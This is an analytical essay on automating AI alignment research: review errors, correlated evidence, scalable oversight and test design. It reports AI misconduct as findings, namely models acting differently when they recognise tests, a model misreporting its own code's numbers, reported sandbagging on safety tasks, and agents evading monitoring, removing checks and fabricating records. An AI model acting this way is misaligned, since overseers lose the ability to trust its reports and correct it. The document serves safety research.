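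Leike thinks the stand-ins already work fairly well. In *Alignment is not solved*, he calls automated audits very imperfect but the best measure available, and says they showed large improvements during 2025. Audits could mislead if models recognise that they are being tested, and Anthropic checked for this. It found and removed a training dataset that made Claude Opus 4.5 much more likely to recognise tests, and the resulting model was less aware of tests and behaved better.

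This is good evidence that the improvement in that model did not come just from spotting tests. But Anthropic could make the check only because it had already thought of the problem and because people can still read and understand what its models do. Leike expects this to change as models become more capable. Developers would then be trying to raise a score on a test "that you can't look at and don't fully trust". So for present models Leike answers the worry about stand-ins, but he largely concedes it for much stronger ones.

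### Errors that survive review

When people grade a model's research during training, they penalise the mistakes they notice. Suppose a model makes 100 obvious mistakes and 100 subtle ones in a batch of reports, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious ones but only 10% of the subtle ones. If training removes each kind of mistake in proportion to how often reviewers catch it, 10 obvious mistakes and 90 subtle ones remain.

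| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| All mistakes | 200 | 100 |
| Mistakes that reviewers catch | 100 | 18 |
| Mistakes that reviewers miss | 100 | 82 |

After the training, the model makes fewer mistakes of both kinds. But the reviewers see an improvement of 82%, while the number of mistakes that get past them has fallen by only 18%, so they would probably come to trust the model too much. If the model also wrote twice as many reports, 164 mistakes would get past them, more than before the training.

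Bowkis and colleagues call this effect optimisation pressure. Greenblatt, writing in *Transformer*, describes a related effect in which reinforcement learning discourages a model from pointing out problems in its own work, because it would lose reward for them. Users of Claude Opus 4.5 found glaring problems that the model had not mentioned, though it identified them immediately when asked. Asking takes little effort and is worth doing, but it only helps with mistakes that the model can recognise.

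AI mistakes may also be unlike human ones, so reviewers may not think to look for them. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and reveal the test's purpose to the model under study, a mistake a human researcher would be unlikely to make. Its writing could also reveal that it is a test, because models can sometimes tell who wrote a text from clues that people do not notice. As agents produce more papers, reviewers will have less time for each one, and they may eventually face arguments that no person can follow.

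Human research has undetected errors too. Transformer cites a 2006 paper that helped establish a theory about the cause of Alzheimer's disease. The paper contained clear evidence of fraud, yet the theory guided the field for nearly 20 years, possibly in the wrong direction. If the alternative to AI research is human research of this kind, hidden errors alone are not enough reason to reject AI research.

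Bowkis and colleagues accept that assessments written by people could fail in the same way, and claim only that errors will be harder to find in AI-written research. This is plausible, and the First Proof referees saw proofs that covered the routine parts in detail and skimmed over the hardest step. But Bowkis and colleagues support the claim with reasons and examples rather than a measured comparison, and they say that many of the errors current models make are still fairly easy to catch.

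### Ten favourable papers

People can also make a mistake when they combine the findings of sound papers. Bowkis and colleagues imagine that agents have written ten papers, each giving some evidence that a new model is not scheming. They give no figures, but invented ones can show how large the mistake could be.

Suppose the developer starts with a 20% chance that the model is scheming, which is odds of 0.25. Each paper has a 90% chance of being favourable if the model is safe and a 30% chance if it is scheming. All ten turn out favourable. If the papers are independent, each one divides the odds of scheming by three:

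odds after ten papers = 0.25 × (0.3 / 0.9)¹⁰ ≈ 0.000004

This leaves about four chances in a million that the model is scheming.

Now suppose that all ten papers rely on the same assumption, and that it has a 10% chance of being false. Bowkis and colleagues use the example of the persona selection model, a theory that explains how a model behaves by the human-like character it has learned to play. If the theory is wrong, the papers may be unable to tell a scheming model from a safe one, and each would be favourable 90% of the time either way. The calculation becomes

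odds after ten papers = 0.25 × (0.9 × (0.3 / 0.9)¹⁰ + 0.1) ≈ 0.025

which is a probability of about 2.4%, nearly 6,000 times higher than before. Almost all of the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the assumption is false. More papers that share the assumption cannot reduce that risk.

| Number of papers, all favourable | Chance of scheming if papers are independent | With a shared assumption; if false, papers are favourable 90% of the time | With a shared assumption; if false, papers are always favourable |
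|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7% | 9.1% | 9.2% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 3.2% | 3.9% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 2.5% | 3.9% |
| 10 | 0.0004% | 2.4% | 5.7% |
| 20 | Practically zero | 2.4% | 10.7% |

In the last column, a false assumption makes every paper favourable whether or not the model is safe, and beyond a certain point, more favourable papers make the model look more dangerous. Even a safe model should produce an unfavourable paper about one time in ten. Twenty favourable papers in a row would therefore happen only about 12% of the time if the papers were informative, but every time if the tests could only give favourable results. This makes an unbroken run of favourable papers some evidence that the tests cannot give an unfavourable result.

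A developer who distrusts AI research might give each paper less weight, for example by dividing the odds of scheming by 1.5 instead of three. Ten papers would then leave a 0.4% chance, still far below 2.4%, and twenty would leave less than 0.01%. This only delays the overconfidence, because the developer still treats each new paper as independent evidence.

Testing the assumption works much better. If another study reduced the chance that it is false from 10% to 1%, the risk would fall from 2.4% to about 0.25%. Basing five of the ten papers on a different assumption would reduce the risk nearly as much, if the two assumptions were equally likely to be false and independent of each other.

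It is hard to know which assumptions the papers share. Two papers that use the same interpretability technique are obviously connected. Other connections are harder to see: the agents may have the same weights and training data, the human reviewers may have the same biases, and everyone may use the same concepts. Checking the papers two at a time is not enough, because three papers can be connected even when every pair is independent. For example, if someone tosses two fair coins and records whether they match, any two of the three results are independent, but together they determine the third.

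The connections between papers can also change suddenly. Many papers might reasonably rely on the assumption that a model cannot do gradient hacking, or deliberately influence how training changes it. If a new model learns to do this, the conclusions of all those papers could become unreliable at once. Investors made a similar mistake before the 2008 financial crisis, when they estimated how likely mortgages were to default together using data from years when house prices had mostly risen.

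A developer could simplify the problem by having an agent pick out a few key papers, but would then have to trust the agent's choice. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* describes most safety arguments as a stack of assumptions that depend on one another, and recommends the more practical approach of automating work on the earliest ones first. For example, a developer should test whether a model would collude with the models it monitors before relying on its reports. This would help a good deal with assumptions that people can list, but not with the ones nobody has noticed.

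### Training proxies

If people cannot reliably grade safety assessments, developers might instead train agents on a proxy task, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests, and hope the agents learn to design good tests.

Learning to predict how models behave in many tests could plausibly help an AI agent design new ones, because the agent may have to learn what makes models lie. But if none of the existing tests can detect a lie that a model tells only to avoid retraining, the agent could predict their results perfectly without learning anything about such lies. It might then design a new test with the same gap and correctly predict that a dishonest model will pass.

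The agent's accuracy on the proxy would look equally good whether or not it had learned to design tests that work. Keeping some of the existing tests out of its training would not show whether it had, because those tests have the same gap. The developer would still have to judge the agent's new tests directly.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest that researchers could either understand generalisation well enough to predict when a skill will carry over, or get better at judging the real task. They worry less about the ordinary shift from training to deployment, since a developer can keep training a model on data from deployment. This further training helps only if someone can grade the new data, so it does not solve the problem with the proxy.

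Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is more optimistic about generalisation. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that reinforcement learning is following the same path as pre-training, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of literary text and did not generalise well. GPT-2 learned from a much broader sample of the internet and picked up unexpected skills. Given a list of house sizes and prices, for example, it could roughly work out the relationship and continue the pattern.

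Reinforcement learning also began with narrow tasks, such as mathematics competitions, and now covers many others. Amodei expects it to produce broader skills in the same way, and says models already generalise substantially from tasks with verifiable answers to tasks without them. The small experiment by Yin and colleagues partly supports him, since training on problems with verifiable answers improved conversation, though less than training on conversation directly. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* mostly agrees with him, but adds that models do somewhat less well out of distribution.

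If Amodei is right, agents may become good at hard-to-supervise tasks even though people cannot grade those tasks well. This would weaken the premise that training leaves hidden errors in their work, but developers would still need a way to tell when the agents had become good enough. Researchers could see that GPT-2 had generalised because they could check its answers, but they have no comparable way to check a judgement about whether a much stronger model is safe.

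Amodei's remaining doubt also concerns tasks whose results can't be verified, such as planning a mission to Mars or making a fundamental scientific discovery. He is almost certain that there is a reliable path to models that do them well, but he can imagine models that master everything verifiable and generalise only partly to the rest. Such models would be particularly risky as safety researchers, because their excellent code and mathematics would make their weaker judgements look more reliable than they were.

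### Scalable oversight

Scalable oversight, the other main option, is meant to help people judge work they could not reliably judge unaided. Developers could begin with ordinary improvements, such as choosing and training reviewers carefully, making agents point out their important decisions, or organising structured discussion among experts. Bowkis and colleagues expect these to help but not to be enough.

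More ambitious methods break a difficult judgement into easier ones. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person may need to judge only the one step that the disagreement depends on. In recursive reward modelling, people train models on easier tasks and use those models to help judge harder ones. If such a method worked, a developer could use it to train agents directly on the real task, or to check whether skill learned on a training proxy had carried over to the real task.

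Bowkis and colleagues point out that the smaller questions may still require difficult judgement. For example, someone assessing a new model might have to decide how much they can learn about it from an experiment on a different model that was deliberately trained to have a flaw. Experts could easily disagree about this, but existing methods assume that one person can answer each smaller question correctly. Breaking up the problem is still useful if the parts are easier than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true of alignment research.

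The answers also have to be combined. Debate treats a claim as a chain of deductions, so the conclusion follows if every step is valid, but a safety assessment combines probabilities that depend on one another. In the example of the ten papers, a reviewer could correctly judge that each paper alone makes scheming less likely, and still end up with four in a million by multiplying the results as if they were independent. A comment on *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* imagines asking a different expert to vouch for each part of a safety argument, such as the mathematics or the system's design, though the commenter would not bet the world on it.

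Carlsmith also doubts that breaking up a problem always works. A large team of average online workers probably could not judge a new string theory paper, even if AI systems divided it into small tasks and debated the points. However, he thinks research at the level of the best human experts is much easier to oversee than research far beyond them, and his plan initially requires only the easier kind of oversight.

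When people cannot tell whether a paper is right, they can instead evaluate the agent that wrote it, by studying its behaviour on questions with known answers or using interpretability to examine how it reaches its conclusions. Carlsmith thinks that studying behaviour can be extremely powerful once scheming is ruled out. This is a good point against Bowkis and colleagues, whose argument assumes that the research agents are not scheming. Such agents will not deliberately behave better on the questions that people can check, though they may still be worse at the others without detecting it.

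Carlsmith's main reply is that developers could first automate the research that experiments can test. They could then use the resulting agents to run huge numbers of experiments on scalable oversight, generalisation, interpretability and the detection of scheming. Better methods in these areas would help people evaluate conceptual work, and so automate that too.

This is the best available answer to the premise that people cannot judge the evidence well, because it offers them a way to improve. But Carlsmith recognises that oversight methods are hardest to test in the fields most like conceptual alignment research, such as philosophy, because experts there often disagree about the right answer. He also accepts that even the first safety assessment is partly conceptual, since someone has to combine the different kinds of evidence.

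Bootstrapping helps less with weaknesses that the agents share. If the agents that test an oversight method have the same blind spot as the agents it will oversee, they may overrate the method. People would need to check some of these tests particularly carefully, or have very different models repeat them, because so much later research would depend on the results.

### Matching human researchers

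Leike mainly argues that an automated researcher need only match people at alignment research and be aligned enough to trust. In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he also said that for many tasks, including alignment research, evaluating work is easier than producing it. Carlsmith similarly argues that anyone who believes people could eventually solve the alignment problem by themselves must also believe that people would recognise a solution.

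This is a fair answer to the premise that people cannot judge the research, as long as it stays at a human level. But researchers disagree about which existing alignment research is good, so it is unclear whose standard the agent should match.

A model could be as good as any single researcher and still make the field worse at correcting its mistakes, because copies of the model may share the same errors. Suppose ten human teams each have an independent 10% chance of overlooking a false assumption. All ten would overlook it only once in ten billion cases. Ten copies of one model, each with the same 10% chance, might all overlook it together in one case out of ten. The true difference is much smaller, because real human teams read the same papers and talk to each other, so their errors are far from independent.

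A reply posted under Leike's essay makes this argument, and adds that fuzzy judgements occur throughout supposedly crisp tasks, so nobody has time to find and check them all. An agent that writes code for an experiment, for example, also decides what to plot and which patterns to mention.

Leike suggests having models replicate their most interesting results many times. Replication would catch many bugs and lucky results, but a copy of the model that makes the same false assumption will probably reach the same wrong conclusion. Another company's model would be a better check, though it will have learned from much of the same text.

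A developer would also have to assess whether people can trust the agent before relying on it, and that assessment could contain undetected errors too. The first assessment should be the easiest, because people would still do much of the work and understand most of the rest.

### Correcting a wrong verdict

None of these replies shows that people could correct a wrong verdict after deployment. Bowkis and colleagues note that even in ordinary science, later experiments correct mistakes less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test. They also note that a field's findings can become less reliable over time.

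Gradual progress offers some protection. According to another comment on *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, AI progress has been fast but continuous, and more frequent releases have made each step smaller. Developers can also deploy a model in stages, with few permissions and close monitoring, and withdraw it if it misbehaves. A wrong verdict would then still be serious, but developers might be able to reverse it.

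These precautions should work well against flaws that cause small problems before large ones, but much less well against a model that behaves well until it has a real opportunity to do serious harm. Its early record would look the same as a safe model's, so the developer would have no reason to reopen the assessment and would probably give the model more permissions.

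## What tests would show that the generalisation is reliable?

A developer who cannot rely on a model's early record has to get evidence from tests. Testing generalisation requires tasks whose answers the testers know and the model does not. The tasks should also resemble the research that nobody can check, but the closer the resemblance, the less likely anyone is to know the answers. Bowkis and colleagues propose several designs that partly avoid this problem. They report no results for these designs, but related studies give some idea of how such tests would go.

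### Hidden tests

A developer can hold back some tests while building a method or training a model, and run them once at the end. These tests are most informative if they differ in known ways from the ones used during development. For an agent that looks for lies in transcripts, testers could change the scenario (a sales call instead of a medical appointment), the domain (programming instead of conversation), the format (a long log instead of a short exchange) or the size of the model that wrote the transcript. Changing one thing at a time shows which change causes a failure. Some tests should also change several things together, because an agent may cope with long logs and with code but fail on long logs of code.

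Five scenarios, four domains, three formats and three model sizes make 180 combinations. An agent that failed completely on one combination and was perfect on the rest would still average 99.4%, so a pass mark for the average alone is not enough. Testing every combination thoroughly would take thousands of tasks. A compromise that needs fewer tasks is to set a pass mark for each scenario, domain, format and size, and to test only a sample of the combinations.

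Good results would show that the skill holds up under the changes the testers thought of. The automated alignment researchers' methods have partly passed such tests. They improved scores on hidden benchmarks and on larger models, but sometimes lost much of their benefit on a new kind of task. No hidden test can include a model that doesn't exist yet, so the step to a stronger generation of models is always untested.

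### Finished and half-finished research

Testers can also use research that was finished after the model's training ended. They give the agent the original question, withhold the findings, and compare its conclusions with those of the original researchers, as the shadow evaluations did with two unpublished papers. An agent that did well on many such questions would show that it can handle all the small decisions in a real project, which short exercises cannot show.

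The same material could test training proxies. Bowkis and colleagues suggest training models on different proxies and comparing how they do on finished research. If models trained to predict the results of honesty tests also designed better tests, a developer would have some reason to use that proxy again. Older models would suit this experiment because more research has appeared since their training ended. But they are weaker, and a proxy that works for them may not work for newer models.

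This design treats the human researchers' conclusions as the right answers, so it would mark a model correct for repeating their mistakes. For example, a test of this kind in 1880 would have counted "the aether exists" as a correct answer.

A full project also takes an agent days and yields only one result. Another proposal is to give the agent the notes, code and meeting records from the first part of a completed project and ask it to carry on. Human researchers get the same records for comparison. Testers can end the records wherever the next step would be most revealing. For example, the agents in the shadow evaluations rarely changed course after early failures, so a tester could end the records just before the original team abandoned its approach and see whether the agent abandons it too.

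Success would show that the agent has good judgement in the middle of somebody else's project. It would be weaker evidence that the agent could run a project from the start, because people had already chosen the question and ruled out some dead ends. Grading is awkward because the team's actual next step is only one of several reasonable choices, so graders could compare the agent's plan with plans from several people, without knowing who wrote which. The logs can also give away the answer, because a team that suspects it will write notes that hint at it.

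### Tasks that only experts can grade

A developer also needs to know whether people can supervise an agent that knows more than they do. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing this with tasks that an expert can grade but a non-expert can't, such as checking an argument in a field the non-expert never studied. The non-expert supervises the agent using the oversight method being tested, and an expert then grades the same work.

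Suppose non-experts working alone judge 60% of the agent's answers correctly, experts judge 90% correctly, and non-experts using the method judge 81% correctly. The method has closed 70% of the gap between non-experts and experts. The testers should also count how often supervisors accepted wrong answers, because a method can raise average accuracy while making the agent's remaining mistakes more convincing.

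Unlike the others, this design tests supervision directly. However, the gap between a layperson and an expert may be very different from the gap between an expert and a much stronger model. Experts in an existing field have also had later experiments to correct them.

The same approach could help developers decide how to organise the work. In another proposed study, non-experts with help from agents would try to solve research problems whose answers are already known. The researchers would vary how the teams divide and review the work to find out which arrangement most often leads to the correct result.

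### Reports with planted errors

Another test is a contest, proposed by Bowkis and colleagues, in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team looks for them with agents' help. Some of the papers should contain no planted errors, because otherwise a reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting every paper.

The results give a rough estimate of how many genuine errors remain. Suppose testers plant 50 errors, and reviewers find 40 of them and 20 others that nobody planted. If the reviewers also catch 80% of genuine errors, there were about 25 genuine errors, of which five remain. But in AI-written research, the genuine errors will tend to be the kind that human reviewers missed during training, so they may be much harder to find than the planted ones. If reviewers catch only 20% of them, there were about 100, of which 80 remain.

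An informal experiment shows how easily a reader can miss such an error. For *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2, a late-2026 Anthropic model, tasks that tempt a model to cheat. An automated grader marked some of its attempts as cheating. When peralice skimmed them, the model's explanations were so convincing that the grader seemed wrong. On a closer look, peralice found that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code.

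### Forecasts

Testers can check a forecaster's calibration over many questions. They can also score each forecast by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. Answering 50% every time scores 0.25, while a forecaster who always says 90% and is right nine times in ten averages 0.09.

Prediction studies so far have mostly tested predictions about single experiments or pairs of ideas. A safety assessment also depends on how findings are correlated, as in the example of the ten favourable papers, so a forecaster could give the right probability for every finding and still be badly wrong about the whole set.

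Bowkis and colleagues propose testing agents on sets of correlated events. Testers might ask an agent for the probability that at least half the findings in a set will fail, and compare its answers with the outcomes over many sets. This takes a lot of data, because a set of ten findings provides only one observation of how many fail together, so 300 observations would need 3,000 findings. Alignment research doesn't have that many settled results. Testers could use economic or political events instead, but then they would need evidence that the skill carries over to alignment.

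Another proposal would reduce the number of findings that need combining. An agent replaces a large collection of papers with a few new studies that carry the same information. It is scored on how well a second agent, seeing only the new studies, can predict the original papers' conclusions. People could then check a few studies thoroughly instead of many superficially. The weakness is that the score also rewards reproducing any original conclusions that were wrong.

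### Independent replication

Another team can repeat an agent's study in several ways. Rerunning the code shows whether the result was luck, and writing new code from the description may expose bugs. A different experiment on the same question takes the most work but can also test the assumptions behind the first one.

The team should decide beforehand what would count as the same result, because two noisy studies can nearly always be read as roughly agreeing. It should also expect some sound findings to fail. If a replication has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, one in five sound findings will fail on average, and five sound findings will all pass only about a third of the time.

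Outsiders can examine the tests as well as the findings. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project beginning in late 2026. Staff from Transluce, which studies the behaviour of AI systems, will work at OpenAI and assess how well the company's internal alignment evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. This access could reveal flaws that nobody could find from published scores. The announcement came before the work, so it contains no findings.

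### AISafetyResearchBench

A broad benchmark of safety research would let developers compare models on many of these tasks at once. frmsaul (2026) proposed one in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 22 November, but nobody has built it, so it has no tasks, scoring rules or results yet. According to frmsaul, companies already measure such abilities internally and benchmarks exist for particular skills, including AuditBench for finding planted flaws, but no large, widely used benchmark covers the whole field.

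In the proposal, frmsaul favours tasks scored by a number that anyone can check, and follows Carlsmith in calling them "number-go-up" tasks. Examples include auditing games, resistance to jailbreaks and improving the training of small models. Researchers could use the results to judge which tasks they can safely delegate to which model. frmsaul also hopes that companies would compete for the top of the leaderboard and so make their models better at safety research.

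frmsaul accepts that such tasks leave out part of the research. People would still have to decide which numbers are worth raising, and some questions are hard to turn into numbers at all, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models. Those are the questions on which evidence of generalisation is most needed.

Once companies train their models on tasks like those in a benchmark, a high score becomes weaker evidence of how the models would do on unfamiliar research. Keeping part of the benchmark secret and regularly replacing it would help.

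A low score could also mislead, because the model might be deliberately underperforming, which is known as sandbagging. According to frmsaul, OpenAI has caught GPT-6 Astra doing this on safety research tasks. OpenAI wrote in Astra's system card, as quoted by Transformer, that if the model tried to sandbag covertly, the company "would likely be unable to catch it". A benchmark could help detect sandbagging by pairing tasks that need the same skills, one for a safety project and one for an ordinary product. If a model did much worse on the safety version, either it was sandbagging or the tasks were less alike than they seemed.

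### How many trials are enough?

If a model fails at a task with probability p, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

highest plausible failure rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works well once there are more than about 20 trials.

| Independent trials without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as (95% confidence) |
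|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The first row also applies when every attempt fails. Both papers in the shadow evaluations were rejected, which is compatible with a success rate of up to 78%. Two verdicts rule out very little, so those evaluations are valuable mainly for what they showed about how the agents worked.

Long projects require much more reliability at each step than short ones. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete 20 independent steps without an error only 36% of the time. To have a 95% chance of completing all 20, it needs to be right about 99.74% of the time at each step, and confirming that would take nearly 1,200 steps without a failure.

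All of these figures assume independent trials. Suppose the 300 trials are ten questions about each of 30 research projects. An agent that misunderstands a project may get all ten of its questions wrong, so the tenth question adds much less information than the first. A standard approximation is

effective number of trials = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

where m is the number of questions per project and r is the correlation between answers about the same project, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always right or wrong together). With a correlation of 0.5, the 300 questions are worth about 55 independent ones, and a clean record limits the failure rate to about 5% instead of 1%. With a correlation of 1, they are worth 30, and the limit is nearly 10%.

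Testers cannot estimate the correlation from a record without failures, because they cannot see whether failures come in groups. It's safer to count projects instead of questions, unless other evidence shows that the questions are nearly independent.

### Leaked answers, repeated attempts and lenient graders

A test with many trials can still be worthless if the answers leak. A paper published after a model's training ended may have appeared earlier as a talk or draft, and an agent with web access may find it. The wording of the task can also give the result away, because people who know the answer tend to mention the details that turned out to matter. Testers can check for leaks by asking the model to guess the finding from the question alone. If it usually guesses right, either the answer has leaked or the task is too easy.

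Allowing repeated attempts can also make a model look more reliable than it is. A model that succeeds half of the time will succeed at least once in five independent attempts about 97% of the time. That figure is relevant to proving theorems, where a program can pick out the correct attempt. When nobody can check a judgement, a developer can't tell which attempt to use, so the relevant figure is the 50% chance that a single attempt is right.

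A third danger is a grader with the same weaknesses as the model. *Long-Form Tasks*, by Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink at the UK's AI Security Institute, had language models write instructions for difficult laboratory procedures and another model grade them against an expert's list of requirements. When human experts regraded a small sample of passing answers from one task, they marked down more than 70% of them. The automated grader had often accepted a generic description where the list required a specific one. The experts kept closely to the same list, so higher personal standards do not explain the difference.

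The models in that study date from 2024, and newer graders are probably better, but repeated grading still cannot remove a consistent leniency. Pencharz and colleagues ran the grader ten times on each answer and took the median score, which reduces only random error. The experts also checked only answers that had passed, so their regrading could not show how many good answers the grader had failed.

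### Evaluation awareness

A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test, which is called evaluation awareness. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses this as a limit on what fixed tests can show. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), OpenAI says that each generation detects tests more easily, from clues such as artificial data or inconsistent replies from simulated tools. A newer model may therefore recognise a test that seemed realistic to an earlier one.

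Models can recognise a test and still behave worse in it than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six OpenAI models responded to warnings they came across while working, both in a safety test and in similar situations from real use. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, Infobae reports. They mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of the real cases.

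What the model thought the test was for seems to have mattered more than whether it recognised a test:

| Attempts at the test | Success rate |
|---|---|
| All attempts | 46.1% |
| The model worked out that it should respect warnings | 61.3% |
| The model thought it should resist malicious instructions | 22.8% |

A model that mistakes a genuine warning for a trick will presumably ignore it, which would explain the low figure in the last row. Hsu and Arnesen also varied what they told the agent about the test. Telling it only that this was an evaluation made no significant difference. Its success rate rose substantially when they told it the correct objective and fell substantially when they told it a wrong one. This experiment is better evidence of cause than the table, because the researchers chose what each agent knew. The comparison with real use is less certain, because the situations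 matched only approximately.

In one environment where models could cheat, peralice added a line saying that the environment was "part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour". Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The Fable 5.2 result may still fit with Hsu and Arnesen's finding about objectives, because the added line hints at what the benchmark measures. It comes from a single environment and a few days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative.

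Anthropic also looks for evaluation awareness inside its models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools found signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, a reader cannot tell which way to adjust the audit's results.

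Researchers cannot rely on a model to say when it suspects a test. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that during training that rewarded only abilities, o3, a 2025 model, went from saying it was being tested in 2% of alignment tests to saying so in 20.6%, although it had not trained on such tests. In one test that tempted the model to falsify a log, the rate of reasoning about how someone might monitor or grade it then fell from 54.9% to 2.7% by the time of release, and the rate of misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not tell whether the model had become better behaved or had stopped writing those thoughts down. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports that Anthropic has also acknowledged that its models may recognise tests more often than researchers can detect.

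Evidence from real use partly avoids the problem. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe overselling and severe evasion of monitoring in around 2% each. A sample this large gives a precise estimate of how often misbehaviour that the monitors can recognise occurs, but it misses whatever they can't recognise. Agents can also be used to search hard for failures. Infobae reports that OpenAI's auditing agents found models that had used other people's credentials, removed checks in their way and fabricated records. Such searches can prove that a fault exists, but they don't show how often it occurs.

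### A worked protocol

Suppose a developer wants an agent to judge whether honesty evaluations are valid, meaning that dishonest models fail them and honest ones pass. Many evaluations only ask a model what it would do, which is a common reason to doubt them. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) compares a short question about whether a model would copy itself to avoid replacement with what an agent in that position would see. The news of its replacement might be one email among lunch plans, office chat and a fire safety policy. The paper argues that answers to the question are unlikely to reveal how the agent would behave, though it describes its evidence as preliminary. A useful reviewing agent should at least notice this kind of flaw.

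The developer could test the agent as follows:

1. The testers collect 60 sound evaluations and 124 flawed ones, adapting each flawed one from a different original so that the trials are reasonably independent.
2. They check every evaluation on pairs of models, one trained to lie in certain situations and the other honest. A sound evaluation tells the two apart. Outside experts confirm each flaw.
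3. The flaws are of four kinds, with 31 examples of each. The evaluation asks what a model would do instead of letting it act, gives away its purpose, rewards something other than honesty, or leaves out an important kind of lie. The people who build the agent never learn that the last kind is in the test.
4. The agent sees each evaluation once, as part of what looks like ordinary work, in the same harness that the developer will use later. It has no web access. It gets credit for rejecting a flawed evaluation only if it identifies the flaw, and experts grade its reasons without knowing who wrote them.
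5. A separate copy of the agent sees the same evaluations with a notice that this is a test and what the test measures. Its answers don't count towards the result, but they show whether the notice changes the agent's verdicts.

Before the first run, the testers publish these pass marks:

| Measure | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Flawed evaluations that the agent accepts | At most 2 of 124 |
| Flawed evaluations of the unannounced kind that it accepts | At most 1 of 31 |
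| Sound evaluations that it accepts | At least 48 of 60 |
| Difference in accuracy with and without the notice | At most 5 percentage points |

The first pass mark is the strictest because accepting a flawed evaluation does the most harm. An agent that accepts 5% or more of flawed evaluations has less than a 5% chance of meeting it. Requiring a perfect score on 59 flawed evaluations would give the same assurance with less work, but an agent with a true error rate of only 1% would fail that test almost half of the time, whereas it would pass the larger test about 87% of the time.

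The second mark is much weaker evidence, because one mistake in 31 is compatible with an error rate of up to about 14% on the unannounced kind of flaw. That row is also the most informative about generalisation. A developer who needed more assurance about it would have to build more examples of that kind of flaw, or withhold several different kinds.

The developer must also avoid testing version after version until one passes. If ten versions of an agent each had a true error rate of 5%, the chance that at least one would meet the first mark would be about 40%. Requiring any version that passes to pass again on a completely new set would reduce this to about 2%.

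Researchers could reasonably use an agent that met every mark to screen evaluations of the kinds in the test. The result might not hold for models that became dishonest on their own, since they may lie differently from the models in step 2 that developers trained to lie. Testers would also need new evaluations for the next generation of agents, which might recognise the old ones.

How far a developer can trust the agent's approval depends on what share of the evaluations it receives in real use are sound. Suppose an agent approves 5% of flawed evaluations and 80% of sound ones. If half of the evaluations it receives are sound, about 6% of those it approves will be flawed. If only a tenth are sound, about 36% will be. The developer would have to keep checking a random sample of the incoming evaluations by hand to estimate that share.
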